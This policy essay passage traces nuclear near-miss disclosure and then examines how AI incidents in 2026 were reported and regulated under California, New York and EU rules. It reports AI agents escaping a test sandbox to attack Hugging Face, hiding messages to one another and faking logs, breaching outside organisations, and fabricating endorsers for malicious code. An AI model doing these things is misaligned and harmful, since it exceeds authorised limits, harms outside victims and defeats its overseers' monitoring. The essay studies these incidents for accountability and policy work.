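Historians' doubts about particular cases are a different problem. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure and Miles is right about Able Archer, two of the thirteen cases were much less dangerous than Chatham House thought. In a later paper for the same institute, Unal and colleagues (2022) acknowledged "a great deal of debate" over which incidents were close calls. The argument for a ban can survive the loss of several examples, since one real near-miss is enough to show that the probability is above zero, which few people ever disputed. The more controversial claim, that the danger was greater than governments believed, depends on how many of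 the cases are sound.

### The treaty in December 2026

By late 2025, 74 states had joined the treaty and 25 more had signed but not ratified it. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), a post on a personal policy blog, gives a total of 101 states, probably by combining the two groups. Fewer states attend the treaty's meetings. According to the Arms Control Association, 55 members and 31 observer states attended the meeting before the review conference.

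The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by warning that nuclear risks were rising (allAfrica, 2026). In *TPNW First Review Conference*, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, described the risk of nuclear use as arguably the highest since the Second World War. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

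The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration they attacked the "fallacy" of deterrence policies that "create unacceptable nuclear risks", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press. The declaration also still covered the danger of accidents. The most practical decision was to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but the members postponed the trust fund that would pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)).

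This is partly because the members have no nuclear weapons to make safer. The nuclear powers do meet other governments at NPT review conferences, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, and disputes also held up the 2026 conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### Failsafe reviews

Governments with nuclear weapons have been more willing to look for weaknesses privately. In a failsafe review, a government examines its own safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. It can do this without a treaty, inspections or a rival's agreement.

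The United States held its first failsafe review in the early 1990s at the urging of Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary who had taken the SRAM-A off alert bombers, appointed Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it. Her committee studied whether the command system could both carry out a real order promptly and prevent a false one. It considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the review with more than 50 steps.

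Outsiders can check what happened to only a few of the 1992 advisory committee's recommendations. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds strong evidence that the Pentagon put coded locks on its missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. Hardly any public information exists about what became of the plan for destroying missiles in flight. Much of the committee's report is still secret, including everything it recommended about China.

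Nunn began campaigning for a second review in 2020 with Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who runs NTI with him. In the defence act for 2022, Congress required an independent review similar to Kirkpatrick's. The Biden administration agreed that it would cover the weapons, the command and communications network, and the systems that warn of an attack. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. NTI reports no findings, so the public cannot tell what the reviewers recommended or whether anyone has acted on it.

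The old near-misses may have made Congress more receptive, but little evidence connects them to the mandate. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists "false warning of an attack" among the dangers to examine, but its main reason for a new review is the threat of cyberattacks on nuclear systems. Andreasen, who worked on defence policy at the White House in the 1990s, illustrates the danger with the films *Fail Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Crimson Tide* and mentions no real false alarms. As with *WarGames* in 1983, a well-known film may do more to persuade politicians than a document few have read.

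NTI has since held workshops on failsafe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

### Keeping people in control

Several governments have also promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Advocates of such promises often cite Petrov.

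None of the promises is a treaty, and nobody can verify them. The Trump administration does not intend to write a new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so no later review has repeated or withdrawn the American promise.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is also limited to the decision to launch, whereas the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened earlier, in the warning systems. If a president ordered a launch because of one mistaken computer warning, a human would still have made the decision. The American promise is better on this point because it extends to the information that reaches the president, but how much a person in the loop can help depends on the independent evidence and time they have.

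### What late disclosure can and cannot do

Historians who write decades later can often use records from both sides. In November 1983, Americans could not read East German files or ask Soviet generals what they were thinking. Retired officials also have less to lose by talking, and the weaknesses they describe may no longer be useful to an enemy. Late disclosure also lets researchers compare incidents from several countries, as the Chatham House report does, which makes it harder to blame each one on a faulty chip or a careless officer.

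Late disclosures can also correct early accounts, though corrections spread slowly. Kimball's essay originally placed Brzezinski's night call in November 1979, and Inter Press Service still carries that version. In March 2020, after the National Security Archive published new documents, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980. But in the corrected text he still blames simulation software, which caused the November alarm, instead of the faulty chip that caused the June one.

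Immediate disclosure reaches people who can still act, as it did with the SRAM-A missile in 1990. Early accounts are usually incomplete, and officials may control most of the facts in them, but reporters and legislators can question those officials while their decisions can still be reversed.

Late disclosure is also unreliable, because governments choose what to release and can change their minds, as the State Department did with Perroots's memo. This makes the most open countries look the most dangerous. Lewis and colleagues therefore asked readers not to punish Britain and the United States for publishing more than others. They found no reported near-miss in China but warned that this was not evidence of safety.

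Parts of the report that Kirkpatrick finished 34 years ago are still secret. If the government treats the 2024 review the same way, parts of it will still be secret in 2058.

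## What do AI companies have to disclose when something goes wrong?

As of December 2026, an AI company usually does not have to disclose an incident if nobody gets hurt. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but most of their clauses apply only after serious harm. The public has learned about harmless incidents mainly from victims, outside testers, journalists and the companies' voluntary statements.

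### A breach that stayed private for over a year

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and, they believed, was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The damage was probably small, because the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. But outsiders could not ask about the breach until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff learned of it.

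### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident of 2026 became public because the victim disclosed it first. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off, and they had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

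Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it without help from OpenAI, which had not yet connected the attack with its own testing. Tom's Hardware, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face where the attack had come from.

OpenAI published only a summary at first. According to a separate Fortune (2026) article, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating, and the next day OpenAI promised a full technical report without giving a date. That report described two earlier warning signs. OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and they had caused an outage in an internal system in early July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also investigated and found that the agents had left each other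 secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the earliest incident had happened in April. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

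That first account was incomplete and partly wrong. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR. The company also withdrew its view that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. It now blamed reckless behaviour and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

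The correction supports publishing early and then continuing to investigate. If Anthropic had waited until September to get the story right, the public would have known nothing for six more weeks. But a company that publishes a mild account and never revisits it could leave the public with the wrong impression, and no law required Anthropic to revisit this one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident that July. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' filters. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such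 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It told the affected people and the platform they were using before publishing. On the day of the report, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) carried a statement from Anthropic calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely. Both organisations published longer studies of the models' behaviour on 23 October. AISI (2026) looked at why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project, and Anthropic's *An alignment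 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs in which its model had overstepped.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the public knew | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | *New York Times* |
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
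| Three other Claude incidents | From April 2026 | July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July 2026 | By 21 July 2026 | The attack on 16 July, its source on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| AISI test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | AISI |

In 2026 the long delays came before anyone had noticed the problem. The January incident, for example, went unrecognized for most of the eight months before it was disclosed. But the table can include only incidents that became public, and its most open disclosures all date from a few weeks when each disclosure put pressure on the next company.

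OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures when KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July. An incident at Meta came out through the press. The news site The Information reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and Reuters relayed the report on 5 August. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites the Reuters story.

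### Risk reports and a model that never came out

Companies also disclose problems that have not caused an incident. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters' summary of the *Journal* report, the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

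The decision looks like a safeguard working, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of it. It also shows a gap in the rules. California requires a developer to publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model, so no report is required for a model that does too badly to be released, even though its developer may still be using it internally.

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the danger from its own models. In August 2026 it rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part of the report and published its conclusions on 20 October. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

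METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much damage. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of the public version could therefore have correctly concluded that the risk was low while trusting the monitoring too much, and the monitoring will matter more as models improve. The public knows this only because Anthropic let an outside group see the withheld material and publish a critical opinion of it.

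Companies grant this kind of access voluntarily. For its own test incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, a wide range of records and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. But in September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI had discovered one of the summer's most serious incidents during this kind of testing.

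### Three sets of rules

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies don't have to report anything under it yet. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

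| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" of four kinds, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same four kinds | A "serious incident" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
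| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the type |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
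| Does the public see it? | No, apart from an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on these risks | No section of its own; the state's general labour law applies | The EU's general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors |

Even when California requires a report, it requires little detail. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed what they would want to know about the Hugging Face attack, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI later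 answered the last question in its technical report, which no law required it to publish.

California also receives confidential summaries of the larger developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from the documents the law requires them to publish. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than a silent omission, but readers cannot tell from the description whether the missing material would change the conclusion, as it partly did for METR.

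### Does an event without harm count?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

1. **Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Theft alone does not count. A foreign government could copy a company's best model, and under this clause the company would not have to report it until somebody was hurt.
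2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Nothing in 2026 came close.
3. **The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.** The models that attacked Hugging Face were arguably out of control, but they injured nobody.
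4. **A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the clause on deception can cover an event that caused no harm, and only if all of its conditions are met. KQED was too definite when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and so did not require the company to report the Hugging Face attack. The exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena concluded more cautiously that OpenAI was "arguably" not obliged to report the attack.

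Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their logs makes deception much easier to argue. The remaining difficulty is showing catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet because the attack did little financial damage and was a long way from causing mass casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases where a model evades its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both on a small scale, so a court could decide either way.

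The summer's other incidents are less likely to qualify. The clause covers only deception of the developer, and in the AISI test Mythos 5 deceived strangers on the internet. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done in the company's own four incidents. If that is right, the clause does not apply to those incidents either, even though the models broke into outsiders' systems in all four. The 2023 breach of OpenAI would also not qualify, because the hacker took discussions about the technology and did not reach the models.

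Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell whether the companies reported any of this. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Mission Local reported that state lawmakers called it "unclear" whether AI companies were complying. The first official summary is not due until 2027, and it will not name companies.

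The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, except when the incident infringes laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI agent that broke into a database of personal information might infringe data protection law without injuring anyone. The code of practice goes further and sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including those where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. A company that has signed the code would therefore find it harder to stay silent about an attack like the one on Hugging Face under the EU's rules than under California's.

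Still, the EU duty applies to models that a company has put on the European market, and OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model it had never released. It is unclear whether the AI Office could demand a report about such a model. Arnold and Llerena argued that transparency laws should focus less on released models and more on unreleased ones, because companies will probably use their most capable models internally first and may run them with fewer safeguards.

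Under the code of practice, a company that reports a serious incident is supposed to include any data on near-misses that seem to be connected with it. A near-miss on its own does not require a report, so officials would learn of earlier near-misses only after a serious incident had happened.

Every deadline also depends on what the company has noticed. For Anthropic's January incident, California's 15-day deadline would have started running in August, if the incident had been reportable at all. A developer that monitors its models badly has less to report than one that searches hundreds of millions of records, as Anthropic did after finding the fourth case. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena worried that companies would have a reason to assess risks less if only a risk assessment triggered a reporting duty.

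### Who can speak up?

Employees may disagree with their company's decision that it has nothing to report. SB 53 protects those who raise concerns from retaliation, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

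Legislators narrowed the protection before the law passed. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final Assembly vote, records that they removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law to $1 million. Several of the 2026 incidents happened at the outside firms that build and run many of the tests, and those firms' staff do not work for the developer.

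SB 53 gives little protection to an employee who discloses a harmless incident. If the law did not require the company to report the incident, the company broke no reporting rule by staying silent, so the employee has to show a substantial danger to be protected. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the 2023 breach became public.

That breach also shows how hard these disputes are to judge from outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. Aschenbrenner said the stated reason was leaking other information and called the firing politically motivated, according to the *New York Times*. OpenAI told the paper that his security concerns had not led to it. SB 53 might protect a memo like his today,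 but probably only if it linked the theft of secrets to a catastrophic danger.

New York relies on its general labour law, which covers contractors and former employees who report a violation or a substantial danger to public safety. They normally have to raise the problem with the employer before going to a public body. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It also covers job applicants, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. But it only covers information about breaches of EU law, so it too gives limited help to someone who wants to reveal an incident the company was entitled to keep quiet.

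### Amendments and federal pressure

New York's legislature passed a broader version of its law in 2025, covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of a model. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law adopted California's definition. Its reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's, but it no longer covers most near-misses.

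The summer's incidents produced some pressure for stricter rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, but after the attack they publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They wanted reports to contain enough detail for officials to act on, but would allow more time for less urgent cases and let companies submit anonymised and combined accounts, somewhat as pilots can through NASA's reporting system. They also wanted regulators to have investigative powers, so that a company could not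 settle the matter with a brief summary. Companies might object that more reports mean more leaks and more work during an emergency, so Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first and the details later.

Most federal effort has gone into limiting state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in July 2026 Arnold and Llerena still treated the state reporting duties as binding.

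According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the European Union law's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow that standard instead, and the standard does not have to require any report to California.

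## Would undisclosed AI incidents pass without political effect in the same way?

An AI incident that stays inside a company would probably have as little public effect as Petrov's alarm did in 1983. But AI incidents seem harder to hide than a false alarm in a Soviet bunker, and those that became public in 2026 drew a strong political reaction even though they injured nobody. By early December, it had led to many investigations and some voluntary federal guidance, but no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

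### Noticing the danger

In 1983 American analysts had only part of the evidence about the Soviet alert and explained it away. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face. Muncaster (2026) reports in Infosecurity Magazine that agents running on an unreleased research model discovered in May how to leave each other messages in an internal store for software packages. On 5 July OpenAI's security team opened an incident and happened to clear the messages, without knowing the agents were communicating there. By 8 July the agents were hiding messages in directory names, and the attack began the next day.

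OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Engineers can patch a security flaw, but a model that tends to use such strategies may cause quite different trouble elsewhere.

Some employees had been worried for months. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two of them emailed executives to complain that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. This is closer to Sandia's long campaign over the SRAM-A than to Able Archer, because the people who saw the danger could not get a decision from the people in charge.

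AI companies have an advantage over the American analysts of 1983 because they hold the relevant records. The Americans needed a defector and several years to learn what the KGB had thought, while a company can search its own logs in weeks. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own once OpenAI had disclosed the attack. The known delays in recognising incidents are therefore months rather than years. But logs help only if somebody reads them, and METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of theirs. The nuclear record is no guide to this problem, because NORAD's faulty chip could not falsify the evidence of its failure.

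### Who finds out

A government can imprison people who reveal classified information, but a company has to rely on contracts, trade secrecy and control of its own files to keep an incident secret. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after the news site Vox reported it.

Company secrecy is weaker than classification at first but may last longer. Jones's memo on Goldsboro survived because the US government keeps archives, and it came out because the law lets people request government records. Nobody can file a freedom of information request with an AI company. California requires AI companies to keep unredacted safety documents for only five years, whereas Jones's memo took 44 years to emerge. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from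 September 2026, recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

Officials may also learn of an incident when the public does not. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it's still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all (Fischer and Presta 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In the United States, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a way for developers to alert the federal government (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

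Three federal agencies published guidance the day after that appointment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

- In a **control incident**, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits or human oversight that its operator imposed. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
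- A **control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

These definitions cover far more than California's law does, because neither requires harm. But all ten practices in the guidance are voluntary, including notifying the government and informing the public.

AI incidents could become as secret as nuclear ones if reports go mainly to the Pentagon. There is good reason to worry about that, because secret warnings about the SRAM-A nuclear missile achieved little until a newspaper reported the problem. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

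AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also agreed in March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found the details of how companies use it unclear.

AI agents weaken company secrecy most by acting on the internet, where strangers may notice them. Google did not tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it nearly two months later. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta cite both cases as evidence that companies still decide how and when to report.

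Each of these cases had a victim outside the company. If an agent deceives its supervisors or copies itself within the company's own network, no outsider can complain. Such incidents are the closest equivalent to Petrov's alarm, and nobody outside the companies can estimate how many there have been.

### Running the accident again

Researchers can repeat an AI test and count how often a behavior recurs, whereas nobody could repeat the Goldsboro crash to measure how often the arm/safe switch would move.

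In AISI's July challenge, a model acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that mix of models and that task was probably between 4 and 15 per cent. AISI also replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Such replays are the kind of simulation that March and colleagues recommended, and they can use the same model that caused the original incident.

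This makes it much harder to dismiss an incident as a fluke. But outsiders can repeat a test only if they have the model, and OpenAI never released the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In November a British parliamentary committee pointed out that AISI relies on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. Unlike a mechanical switch, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

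### "Caught in testing"

In 1980 the Pentagon reassured the public that "human safeguards" would catch any false warning. An AI company can make a similar argument that an incident happened during a test, and that tests are meant to find problems. That is reasonable when the model stays inside the test, but in the best-known incidents of 2026 the models reached real systems, and outsiders did much of the work of catching them. Hugging Face stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code from the AISI test. The Pentagon could take some credit for NORAD's officers because they worked for the organisation whose computer had failed.

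In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" to itself and the world, which is far more than the Air Force ever admitted about Goldsboro. Some critics distrust this candour. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that journalists and researchers too readily accepted industry stories about the power of AI agents. According to Higgins, OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly, and they had followed a logical path to an outside server.

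Companies have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful. But METR counted 1,206 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Over 700 of them took part in the attack. Better restrictions might have prevented the attack, but poor restrictions don't explain why so many agents cooperated in breaking into another company.

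Others accept that the incident was serious but object to blaming the software. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may inadvertently help the company defend itself. They want investigators to examine how OpenAI designed the test and what its managers decided. Sagan made much the same objection when officials blamed a 46-cent chip for NORAD's false alarms.

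So most people who followed the attack saw it as a failure, unlike many readers of the Goldsboro story, but they disagreed about whose failure it was. That affects the remedy. If the model was at fault, the remedy might be more alignment research or a way to shut models down, but if managers were careless, it might be to make companies pay for the damage.

### Washington in 2026

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting individually. The NORAD alarms, which could have helped start a nuclear war, led to one Senate inquiry, two days of House hearings and an audit.

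Proposals for new laws came just as quickly. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The sponsors had probably been preparing the bill already, as Kingdon would have expected, since two days is very little time to write one. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

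In September, warnings from insiders seem to have alarmed Congress more than any new incident did. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) attributes the alarm to people at Anthropic who had warned that AI could end humanity. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill, and sources told the news site Semafor that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the reason (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The summer's attacks had probably made such warnings easier to believe, so it is hard to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the attacks.

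By the middle of the month Congress had plenty of remedies to choose from:

- Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Their bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety campaigners.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. They pressed for a vote in what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called a rare bipartisan moment.
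- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley added a plan to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

No bill had enough support to pass. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and opposed restrictions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Klobuchar's partners included the Senate majority leader, but even he was unsure that their bill would advance.

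The White House moved part of the way within weeks. In late September, six large companies signed an accord with Trump in which they promised layers of controls and audits. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, unable to load a practice form, had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Within days, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure. The applications did no damage, but they had gone to the federal government. The 1968 contamination in Greenland mattered partly because Denmark could make trouble for Washington, and an AI incident may likewise have more political effect when its victim has power.

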